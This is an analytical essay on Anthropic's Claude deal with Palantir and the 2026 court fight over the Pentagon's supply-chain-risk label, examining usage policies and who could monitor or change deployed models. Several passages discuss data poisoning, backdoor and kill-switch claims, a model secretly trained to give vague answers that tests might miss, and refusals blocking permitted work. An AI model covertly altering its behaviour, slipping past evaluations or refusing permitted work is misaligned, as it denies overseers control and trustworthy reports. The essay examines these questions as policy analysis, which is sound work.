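Wiblin's reasoning also applies to part of the complaint against the Palantir deal, though he was not defending the deal. "Safety", like "government control", is not a single scale. A company can consistently believe both that AI might escape human control and that democratic armies should have it. Amodei had publicly called for military superiority through AI a month before the deal, so the deal did not contradict his stated views. This does not answer the narrower complaint that Anthropic's reputation led customers and employees to expect something else. It also would not excuse Anthropic if it let the military break its published rules.

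Wiblin also responded to Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense contractor Anduril, who argued that elected leaders should set the limits on military use and Anthropic should set none. Luckey pointed out that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin accepted that this could be a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not for punishing Anthropic. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants.

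Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued from Amodei's own claims that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company set conditions on it. Wiblin answered that a government's behavior can be predictable without being acceptable. He also doubted that this fear explained the Pentagon's actions, since it had singled out one company. That is a good answer about the Pentagon's motives, but it is less reassuring about Amodei's plan, which requires the state to want AI badly enough to buy it from Anthropic and still accept Anthropic's conditions. Amodei seems to have seen this difficulty. Ma reported that he told CBS a private company could not go on deciding these questions in the long run and that Congress would have to set the rules.

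## The case against the partnership

The deal's critics disagreed about what AI safety means. AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI does to people now, and they objected that a company known for worrying about human extinction was helping institutions that hurt people. AI safety researchers mostly worry about a future catastrophe, and some feared that military work would make Anthropic worse at preventing one. When Hubinger argued that a safety-minded company should concentrate on catastrophe, he was answering his fellow safety researchers, but an ethics researcher would see that focus as the problem.

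### Extinction and present harm

Timnit Gebru, a former co-head of AI ethics at Google, wrote on X about the deal, "Look at how they care so much about 'existential risks to humanity.'" The remark appears in Slashdot's *Claude AI To Process Secret Government Data Through New Palantir Deal*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica.

Gebru gave no argument there, but Time describes a wider complaint that people who hold the ideology behind much AI work would accept almost any means, including rampant inequality and poverty, if that made the safe creation of AI slightly more likely. Gebru wants young computer scientists to ask what ideology lies behind companies that concentrate wealth and expand business models based on surveillance. The complaint extends easily to Anthropic. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, and staying close to the government makes it a little less likely, then the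 people the government watches or bombs hardly count in the calculation.

A month before the deal, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that the debate about dangerous AI had focused on the hypothetical threat of a model helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and for finding targets. For example, a White House executive order required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Almost no model had reached that threshold, so the order did not cover the models that militaries were using.

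Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect three weeks before the deal, promised stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But it set no threshold for a model that helps an army choose bombing targets.

The main example in *Mind the Gap* is Gaza, where Israel's military used the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Khlaaf and colleagues write that these systems made error-prone predictions from personal data and contributed to a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, the general-purpose type of AI that includes Claude. Maven also uses specialized models to detect objects. The example is a good reason to fear that officers will act on a flawed computer-generated list, but it is weaker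 evidence of what Claude would put on such a list.

Khlaaf and colleagues' security argument applies to Claude more directly. Commercial models are trained on huge amounts of text from the web, where an adversary can plant examples meant to corrupt the models. Developers also can't trace all the data and human labor that go into a model, although military engineering normally requires this. The US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that the military might need to keep its AI entirely separate from commercial models. A classified network stops outsiders from sending Claude malicious prompts, but it doesn't undo the effects of anything planted in the training data. This objection should matter just as much to people who want democracies to have the best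 military AI.

Futurism opened its article on the deal with "So much for putting safety first" and called it peculiar to give classified work to chatbots, which were known for leaking sensitive information and inventing facts. It also asked whether Anthropic was motivated by money, since the company was reportedly seeking investment at a $40 billion valuation. Leaks are a smaller worry on an isolated network, but invented facts are just as dangerous there. Anthropic probably wanted the business, but that does not make its reasons for the deal wrong.

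Critics later extended the concern about errors to the whole field. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI companies and safety organizations of "safety revisionism". Engineers who build systems that can kill people normally have to show that the risk stays below a level society accepts. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the AI industry replaced the methods for showing this with vaguer ones, and used talk of an arms race and speculative extinction risks to justify faster military adoption.

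Palantir's accreditation was not evidence that Claude's answers were reliable. The Pentagon ran its own tests, but outsiders don't know how many errors it was willing to accept.

During the 2026 dispute, Khlaaf argued that the debate over companies' "red lines" was hiding the real problem, that generative AI is inaccurate and often right only about half the time. That figure is too general to apply to Claude, because accuracy varies greatly by task and models have improved quickly. But choosing targets requires a far lower error rate than summarizing reports.

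Anthropic can reply that intelligence work also prevents harm to people now. The uses it had permitted included fighting human trafficking and giving early warning of military action. Few ethics critics would object to either, but they worry about who will use Claude and what else it will be used for. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how far the institutions involved can be trusted.

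### Palantir's record

Palantir was an early recipient of money from the CIA's venture capital arm, and critics have long accused it of helping governments spy on civilians, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (Mathews, 2026). Civil liberties groups and some Palantir employees object to its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which began under the Obama administration. Their criticism grew as the Trump administration pushed ICE into an aggressive crackdown in cities such as Minneapolis. In November 2026, the AI Now Institute listed a news report that Palantir had hired a former Democratic senator as the company faced scrutiny in the new Congress.

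A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, wrote that Palantir's technology probably lets police forces shift responsibility for racist policing onto AI, but did not give an example.

Palantir's work on military targeting was public knowledge when the Claude partnership was announced in November 2024. That May, Palantir had won a $480 million deal to work on Maven for the US Army, and Gizmodo's coverage of the Claude announcement described Maven as a prototype for identifying and targeting enemies. Futurism wrote that the partnership put Anthropic in "ethically murky company". In 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote that Palantir's ethical red lines could "increasingly be summarized as 'lol.'"

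Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has denied for more than a decade that the company helps governments spy on their citizens. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had called Palantir "the anti-surveillance company". He told Mathews that the Pentagon was not using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and, as far as he knew, had no plans to. Palantir has an ethics hotline for employees and a privacy and civil liberties team that includes lawyers, philosophers and engineers. Karp also said that technology companies should agree on limits for domestic agencies, but he wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran would build the same tools.

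Karp has an obvious interest in reassuring people, and a hotline does not show that anyone acted on the calls. Even if he is right about surveillance, the limits he describes would apply mainly inside the United States, so they do not address concerns about air strikes abroad.

Two facts weaken the case against Anthropic. The 2024 announcement covered defense and intelligence agencies, which do not include ICE. Palantir also did not depend on Claude, since it had announced in August 2024 that it would offer Microsoft's language models to military and intelligence customers. But Anthropic let Palantir benefit from its reputation as well as its model, even though Anthropic could already reach intelligence agencies through AWS alone.

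### Harm that someone intends

The same Effective Altruism Forum contributor questioned what Anthropic means by safety. The contributor wrote that militaries already use AI to generate and analyze targets faster than people can, seemingly without much oversight. Most requests to Claude would probably be ordinary, but Anthropic could not guarantee this with a written policy, especially on Amazon hardware that it could neither control nor inspect. The contributor argued that Anthropic's decision to go ahead anyway showed it was only trying to stop AI from doing *unintended* harm. Under that definition, it would not be a safety failure if Claude helped a customer do harm that the customer intended.

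This goes too far as a description of Anthropic's rules. The Usage Policy prohibited spreading misinformation, inciting violence and committing fraud, all of which people do on purpose. The weapons threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy also concerns deliberate misuse. But Anthropic intended the safeguards triggered by that threshold to prevent misuse and theft by "non-state adversaries", and it had meanwhile loosened the Usage Policy for selected government agencies.

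Anthropic tried to prevent intended harm, but it trusted people acting for the state more than people acting on their own. It kept its bans on weapons work and censorship, so its trust in the state was limited. The extra trust needs a justification because governments can do far more damage than most criminals. Amodei justifies it by arguing that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves. An ethics critic who looks at the American government's record may not find that enough.

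In another discussion on Hubinger's page, a commenter argued that organizations like Anthropic should put preventing accidents far ahead of preventing misuse, because everyone can agree that human extinction is bad, while trying to prevent misuse usually means joining zero-sum conflicts. The commenter added that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist largely because their founders feared that someone else would build powerful AI first and impose their values on the world. The commenter considered this fear a major cause of the reckless race to build it.

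The commenter's argument is awkward for Anthropic, although it was not about Palantir. A company could say it leaves others to deal with misuse because it wants to stay out of conflicts, but it can't give that reason while supplying one country's military. Amodei's plan for democracies to gain military superiority is also far from neutral.

### What military training might do to a model

The LessWrong commenter who thought the deal made catastrophe somewhat more likely also did not want anyone to dismiss simple arguments without good reasons, because researchers understand very little about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). One such argument is that, other things being equal, a model trained to kill people will cause more problems that involve killing people.

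The best reply to this objection is still that the deal covered only ordinary Claude models. Khlaaf and colleagues describe how this could change, since AI companies were already working with militaries to fine-tune (further train) commercial models on military data. The objection is therefore more a reason to watch what came after the 2024 deal, such as Claude Gov, than to reject the deal itself. It would be much stronger if the commenter had cited an experiment in which military training made a model behave worse on unrelated tasks.

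### Judgment and accountability

The regular critic of Anthropic who agreed with Hubinger's main point still worried that defense work would affect the company's judgment, but did not explain how. Another commenter on evhub described one possible way while discussing the many safety researchers who go to work at Anthropic. The commenter said a workplace influences people in ways that are hard to notice or avoid, even when they are sincerely trying to do what is right. The commenter added that companies and movements develop goals of their own, which subtly affect what the people inside them see.

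Anthropic employees who work on making Claude more useful to the Pentagon may find it harder to believe that the military is misusing it. Accountability could also suffer if officials were lenient with a supplier they needed and secrecy kept the public from judging the work.

When Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop its two contractual restrictions, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Wiblin recounts. This is some evidence against the objection that the partnership would cost Anthropic its independence, since a company that had lost its independence would probably have given in. The government also clearly did not go easy on its supplier.

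But Anthropic's refusal of a blunt demand is little evidence that it would notice a gradual change in how a customer uses its product, which is harder to recognize. The public also learned many of the details only because the two sides went to court. One reader of Wiblin's piece thought the dispute itself created a new threat to accountability. The reader wrote that many people in the effective altruism community were becoming uncritical supporters of Anthropic simply because it was standing up to an obviously bad actor.

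### Rules that Anthropic can rewrite

Another LessWrong commenter thought that nobody should read a usage policy as a commitment, because the company that writes it can change it. The commenter expected Anthropic to drop its ban on weapons development if such work became highly profitable, and thought that people should not regard this as a broken promise, as they would if Anthropic abandoned something it had pledged.

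The events of 2024 partly supported the commenter. Anthropic had already loosened its Usage Policy with the government exceptions, which Futurism called convenient. The Responsible Scaling Policy looked firmer. Anthropic called it a "public commitment", appointed an officer to oversee it and promised a way for employees to report violations anonymously. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) even disclosed small lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. Anthropic described nothing comparable for the government exceptions when it announced the Palantir deal.

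Yet Anthropic could rewrite its firmer policy too. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, describes itself as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". By July, it had reached version 3.4. If Anthropic alone decides on the revisions, outsiders have to trust its reasons, even though revising a safety policy is often sensible because the technology changes quickly.

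The best reply is again the 2026 dispute. The two restrictions were in a contract, so the Pentagon could not ignore them and Anthropic could not quietly edit them. Anthropic kept them when dropping them would have been far cheaper, which would not be expected of a company motivated mainly by money. Still, Anthropic had listed more than two restrictions in June 2024, and the wording of a contract can be disputed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

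### Making the work acceptable

The angriest comment on Hubinger's post warned everyone involved that they might end up with "the blood of millions of people" on their hands. The commenter argued that many engineers in San Francisco had moral inhibitions about building surveillance tools, and that these would weaken if Anthropic, of all companies, did such work. Other companies would then find it easier to hire people for it, and the best surveillance tools would eventually reach dictators.

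The commenter gave two examples of technology companies contributing to atrocities. The commenter accused Facebook of enabling genocide in Myanmar and ignoring it to look politically neutral, and said Saudi Arabia had executed people for social media posts that it found with software by Western developers. The commenter conceded that human extinction might matter more than genocide, but warned that people who had helped with atrocities might have no motivation left to work on preventing extinction.

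Engineers' scruples can matter, since employee protest led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, but the protest only changed who did the work. By November 2024, the norm against defense work was also weakening without Anthropic's help, as OpenAI and Meta were moving into it too. Neither of the commenter's examples involves engineers who lost their scruples because a respected company behaved badly first.

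An engineer who was unmoved by Meta's decision might think differently about military work after Anthropic, the company best known for caution, took it on. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The partnership could also have the opposite effect if Anthropic's restrictions taught engineers to expect limits on military work.

### What Anthropic had promised by November 2024

Critics in both groups accused Anthropic of inconsistency, a narrower charge than causing harm. The charge of inconsistency depends on what the company had promised.

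Anthropic's most general statements did not rule out military customers. A commenter on Hubinger's page summed up the company's mission as safe, powerful and beneficial AI, and Futurism quoted its claim to put "safety at the frontier". Almost any company could endorse these goals, and someone who believes that a strong American military makes the world safer could cite them in favor of the deal.

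The Responsible Scaling Policy was much more specific. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. The policy set two thresholds for stronger protection. One covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the other if it could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also planned to monitor models' ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, but had not yet set a threshold for that ability.

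Anthropic had judged that all its models in 2024 were below both thresholds. The thresholds depended on what a model could do, not on who was using it, so supplying the models to the Pentagon did not break Anthropic's central safety promise. Khlaaf and colleagues had criticized the same gap in government policy. This gap weakens the charge of inconsistency but strengthens the ethics objection, because Anthropic could keep that promise in full and still help an army find targets.

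Anthropic wrote that it was "committed to developing AI responsibly and transparently", but Anthropic, Palantir and AWS named no agency and published no contract.

The other part concerns the Usage Policy. Anthropic acknowledged that catastrophic risks were not the only important ones and left misuse such as fraud and misinformation to that policy. Its basic standard for every model it then had required it to enforce the policy and automatically detect misuse. Anthropic had openly announced the government exceptions and could argue that they were a valid version of the policy, but it would still have had to enforce the remaining restrictions on a classified network run by other companies.

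Many people expected more of Anthropic than it had promised in writing. Its founders left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first, and people worried about AI risk responded by recommending jobs there and investing in the company. Some of them may have assumed such a company would never work with Palantir. Anthropic had not promised that, but it had benefited from a reputation that made the assumption natural.

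## Whether Anthropic could see or control classified use

In November 2024, an Anthropic employee told LessWrong readers that the June exceptions still governed the Palantir partnership. One commenter replied that the terms hardly mattered if nobody at Anthropic could check what the agencies did. The commenter wrote that Edward Snowden's leaks had shown US intelligence and defense agencies spying on Americans even though the law forbade it, and that American agencies had run misinformation campaigns on Facebook against its rules. The commenter argued that agencies might also break a contract with a supplier that couldn't see what they were doing.

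The commenter proposed that a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used Claude in practice, and that Anthropic publish every exception it granted. Very few employees had probably seen the contracts, and secrecy rules might keep them from telling their colleagues, so the employee who had checked internally could have been sincere but misinformed.

This was an outsider's guess about how classified deployments work. Anthropic confirmed much of it in court in 2026, while defending itself against nearly the opposite accusation, that it had too much control over how the military used Claude.

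A developer can restrict how a customer uses its model by writing limits into a contract, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring what people ask it, or controlling which version the customer runs. A contract works only if the customer obeys it or somebody notices a violation. How well the technical methods work depends on what the developer can still do once the model is on someone else's computers.

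### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the Pentagon's use of Claude in a sworn declaration. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on the declaration in her ruling of 27 August 2026.

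In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic wrote that it cannot operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". These are software that monitors a model while it runs.

In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk and records the scores. The monitor can't block a prompt or change an answer, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The government may therefore have a record of suspicious prompts, but it is unclear who reads it, if anyone does. An inspector general with access to the scores could do some of the checking that the LessWrong commenter wanted Anthropic's employees to do.

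Some Anthropic engineers have security clearances, but according to the brief, only the Pentagon can give them access to a deployed model, and they would work for the Pentagon's purposes and under its oversight. Fixing a problem on those terms would not amount to an audit. The commenter's proposal would have needed the customer's consent, and Anthropic and Palantir announced no such arrangement in 2024.

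Anthropic had a reason to play down its own power, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But saying it lacked control also hurt the company, because it told the public that Anthropic could not enforce its own rules. The Pentagon controls the networks and could have contradicted Ramasamy if he was wrong. In Lin's court, it did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and its lawyers relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests new models. His account is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic could not watch classified use directly, though it does not rule out that Anthropic heard about such use from a contractor or an official.

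### What Anthropic could change

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote about hidden backdoors and "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied in its brief that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable Claude. The deployed model is static, so it can't drift in the way Michael described. When the government broke with Anthropic, it ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, but the Pentagon could have kept using any copy of Claude it already had on a classified network even if Anthropic had refused.

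Michael raised the point again in a later declaration in the appeals case, listing ways Anthropic could supposedly still affect its models after delivery. One apparently involved the company's engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that the claims had no basis in fact and that such engineers could get access only if the Pentagon granted it.

Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain, even in general terms, how a backdoor would work. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

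The government had a better argument about training. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery so that the model followed the company's own moral and policy views. Anthropic doesn't deny that it has influence at this stage, and its brief quotes its own evidence that it can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

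Suppose Anthropic disapproved of some military use and trained the next Claude Gov to give vague answers about it. The Pentagon could discover the change only by asking the model the right questions, because the finished model's behavior is stored in an enormous set of numbers that no official could read through to find it.

Anthropic responds that the government does ask questions. Each new model must pass tests that include comparing its behavior with earlier baselines and human answers. These tests would probably catch a model that refused to discuss artillery, but would be less likely to catch a small change that appeared only when a prompt was worded unusually. Lin wrote that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and that this did not set Anthropic apart.

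The secret tampering the government warned about would be possible under any contract, including one that allowed all lawful purposes. Anthropic made this point in its brief and added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public. The government's lawyers also wrote that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. The risk is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models carefully, but it doesn't show that the disagreement over terms made Anthropic more dangerous.

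Anthropic still controlled updates, so it could change the next model or decline to supply one. But either would take time, and the Pentagon could keep using the old model in the meantime. Anthropic therefore had some influence over what the military could do with Claude in future, but no way to stop an operation already under way.

### How the two courts treated the question

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She ruled for Anthropic and treated its lack of access to deployed models as undisputed. She decided the case without a trial, so nobody cross-examined Ramasamy in front of her. She wrote that his declaration added clarity but was not necessary to her conclusion, because the law targeted covert acts and Anthropic had stated its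 restrictions openly. Her ruling shows that the government did not rebut Anthropic's account in her court, not that anyone independently inspected the classified system.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Before the hearing, its judges had asked both sides to explain how Claude works once the Pentagon has it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, focused on what Anthropic does before the Pentagon receives Claude and did not base the decision on a kill switch.

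The law in this second case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that because the list begins with sabotage, "manipulate" must mean something hostile and hidden. Katsas disagreed. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he reasoned that deliberately training a model to refuse certain uses manipulates how it functions, and that with Anthropic this was a "certainty", not just a risk.

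Katsas pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them legally irrelevant.

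Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The words "overly constrained" suggest that he meant a model that stops helping because of its training, though the passage could give the impression that the majority believed Anthropic could turn the model off remotely.

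Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a company that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law was written for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

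The two rulings disagree about the facts less than their outcomes suggest. Lin mostly dealt with whether Anthropic could interfere after deployment, while Katsas dealt with how it had shaped Claude beforehand. They still seem hard to reconcile on one point, because Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically, while Katsas relied on restrictions inside the model.

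Trained refusals and contract terms probably restrict different things. Claude can refuse a request when its wording shows the problem, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. But Anthropic's two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, depend mostly on facts outside the prompt. If an analyst asks Claude to match a list of phone numbers to addresses, the prompt may not show whether the numbers belong to foreign suspects or to thousands of Americans. If another program asks it to rank radar sites, the prompt may not show whether an officer will review the ranking before anyone fires. Anthropic could train Claude to treat both requests as suspect, but then Claude would also refuse a lot of permitted work.

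This also weakens, but doesn't remove, the majority's fear of a sudden refusal. The CDC's trouble with refusals in 2025 involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He could not see the prompts, so what he knew depended on whether anyone had complained. The Pentagon could see them, and according to Anthropic's brief, Michael's memo identified no attempt by the company to disrupt an operation.

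### The operation to capture Nicolás Maduro

One dispute over whether Anthropic could see how Claude was used concerns the January 2026 American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer writing for a privacy professionals' association, noted that the Pentagon had apparently used Claude in Venezuela. Claude's role is unclear. It could have helped plan the raid or only summarized documents for the planners.

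Michael later told Lin's court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. The executive said this to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Lin did not name the operation or the company. The description of the company fits Palantir, and RedState reports that Anthropic itself added to the appeals court's record press articles that identified the operation as Maduro's capture.

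The two sides disagree about what the comment meant. In his memo, Michael wrote that during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under its contract with a main contractor. He treated this as the last sign that Anthropic had become hostile. Amodei wrote publicly in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

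It is undisputed that before the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Lin found that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern.

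Both accounts could be mostly true. An executive can ask a pointed question without the company objecting to anything. But Anthropic was already negotiating for limits, so it should have expected officials to hear such a question as a complaint, especially when it reached them through another contractor.

The episode fits Anthropic's claim that it could not see classified use, since someone who could read the prompts would have had less reason to raise the matter with a software vendor. But the executive knew enough to raise it, so some information had reached Anthropic. It may have come from press reports, in which case Anthropic knew only what was public, or from the vendor, an informal source that Ramasamy's careful phrase about "direct" visibility would not cover. The date and exact wording of the comment would help to identify the source.

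The comment also reached the Pentagon, and the government then used it as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted. Any supplier that relies on its partners to learn how the military uses its product now has a reason to ask fewer questions.

### What survived deployment through a contractor

Once Claude was running on classified systems that other companies operated, Anthropic lost some means of control, and others became weaker.

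| Means of control | After deployment | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Still binding, but Anthropic could not detect a violation itself | The agreements, including any right to audit or duty to report |
| Trained refusals | Still worked, because they are part of the model | What Claude Gov refuses, and how often it refused real requests |
| Monitoring | Anthropic had none, although Claude Gov scored prompts for risk | Who can read the scores, and whether anyone acts on them |
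| Updates | Anthropic could shape or withhold the next model, but not change or recall the current one | The results of the government's tests on new models |

Of these, only the contract could cover the purpose of a request as well as its wording, and it also depended most on the customer. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Michael called this an "approval role" in military decisions.

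Anthropic denied ever wanting such a role and said it had offered contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through the usage policy. Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, the phone call would have given Anthropic power only over officials who chose to make it, since an officer willing to break the rule could skip the call and keep using Claude.

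The LessWrong commenter was right that Anthropic could not check, but went too far in concluding that there was no good reason to expect the contract to limit an agency. The Pentagon negotiated for months to remove the restrictions, which officials would have had less reason to do if they felt free to ignore them in secret. Government lawyers also read contracts, and an official who orders a clear violation has to trust everyone involved to keep quiet. The negotiations suggest that the written terms mattered to senior officials, but they don't prove that every user obeyed. Some officials may also have objected on principle to a company setting terms for the military, or worried that Claude would refuse requests.

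The biggest remaining unknown is what Palantir agreed to. Its software reportedly records what operators and the AI do, so Palantir or its customer could have known much more about classified use than Anthropic did. The companies have not published their agreement, so it is unclear whether Palantir agreed to check those records against Anthropic's rules and report violations, which would have given the contract some enforcement. If Palantir only agreed to pass the rules on to its customers, Anthropic was relying on the Pentagon to police itself.

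## Whether use stayed within the limits described in 2024

Judging whether the military broke Anthropic's rules requires knowing what the rules were, and LessWrong users were already arguing about that in November 2024.

### What "for example" allowed

The Anthropic employee who had checked the Palantir terms cited the company's help page, interpreting it to mean that Anthropic had made an exception only for foreign intelligence analysis. A critic called the help page passage a carefully worded non-denial, because the words "for example" before that exception meant other contracts could contain other exceptions, even one for disinformation campaigns. The critic thought Anthropic could easily have settled the matter by promising to publish every exception.

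If the employee's reading is right, a military planner was not allowed to ask Claude which foreign units to bomb first, because the ban on "the design or use of weapons" still applied. If the critic's reading is right, Anthropic could have allowed this in a contract that no outsider had seen, and everything on its help page would still have been true.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) supports the critic's view, at least on what Anthropic had the power to do. It has the same clause on tailoring restrictions for government customers as the help page, but not the example of intelligence analysis or any list of things that Anthropic can never permit. Another archived copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) has the same effective date, 6 June, but lacks the clause. Anthropic may have added the clause when it announced the exceptions, without changing the date.

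The employee and the critic could both have been right, since the employee was describing what Anthropic had agreed to and the critic was describing what it could agree to. Another commenter suggested that a military contract might waive one clause of the Usage Policy, perhaps replace it with a softer one, and leave the rest in force. Later documents suggest that Anthropic did roughly this for cyber operations.

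### How the stated scope widened

Anthropic, Amodei and a federal court have each described what government customers could do with Claude, or what they were doing with it.

| Date | Stated scope | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Foreign intelligence analysis; the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remain | Anthropic's announcement |
| January 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection" | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
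| 26 February 2026 | Intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations "and more" | Amodei's statement |
| 9 March 2026 | Intelligence analysis, "supporting military operations", and software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations | Anthropic's complaint |
| 16 March 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis, as an example; the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remain | Anthropic's help page |

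The court described the terms that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, while Amodei listed what agencies did. These are different kinds of evidence, because agencies can find new uses for a model without any change in the terms.

The clearest change concerns hacking. In 2024, Anthropic said its ban on "malicious cyber operations" would stay, but by January 2026 the partners' terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could argue that the ban never covered operations ordered by the American government because they are not malicious, though few readers of the 2024 announcement would have guessed that. Judge Lin listed offensive cyber operations among the things that the military terms permitted and the commercial terms did not, so the permission was probably deliberate. For everyone else, the rules became more detailed in August 2025, when Anthropic added a section to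 the general Usage Policy on prohibited attacks against computers and networks.

In its complaint, Anthropic calls the looser terms a "government-specific addendum to the Usage Policy" and gives only one example of what the addendum allows, the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic also says it worked with the Pentagon on "modifications to its usage restrictions" but does not date them. The complaint shows that the terms changed, but not what they were in November 2024, when Palantir began offering Claude on its Secret-level platform.

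In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on 15 February, an Anthropic spokesperson said the government used Claude for "a wide variety of intelligence-related use cases", in line with the Usage Policy. Eleven days later, Amodei added operational planning and cyber operations. Agencies are unlikely to have started both uses in between, so Anthropic's public description probably changed faster than the use itself. The spokesperson was answering questions about the Maduro raid and had reason to make Claude's work sound routine, while Amodei had reason to stress its importance because he was trying to persuade the Pentagon not to drop Claude.

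In March 2026, the outdated help page still implied that Anthropic prohibited offensive hacking for every customer. It also still limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, and it is unclear whether that condition applied to the contracts for Claude Gov.

### When the limits on weapons changed

The 2024 Usage Policy prohibited customers from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. It did not mention firing them, so the June announcement, which banned the "use of weapons", went further than the policy it summarized. But another part of the policy prohibited targeting or tracking people without their consent, and gave "battlefield management applications" as an example. Maven seems to fit that description well. A strict reader might say the clause protected only people, so Claude could help find a radar station but not the soldiers working in it.

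The wording has since become stricter for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which according to ConductAtlas took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It keeps the ban on battlefield management and the clause about government contracts. Only government customers whose contracts allow it may therefore use Claude for targeting.

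The limits on military use moved the other way, though the public documents do not give an exact date. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. According to Fine Day Radio, he thought their usage terms were too restrictive. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had been "asleep". His criticisms suggest that Anthropic's terms still restricted a good deal of military work that summer.

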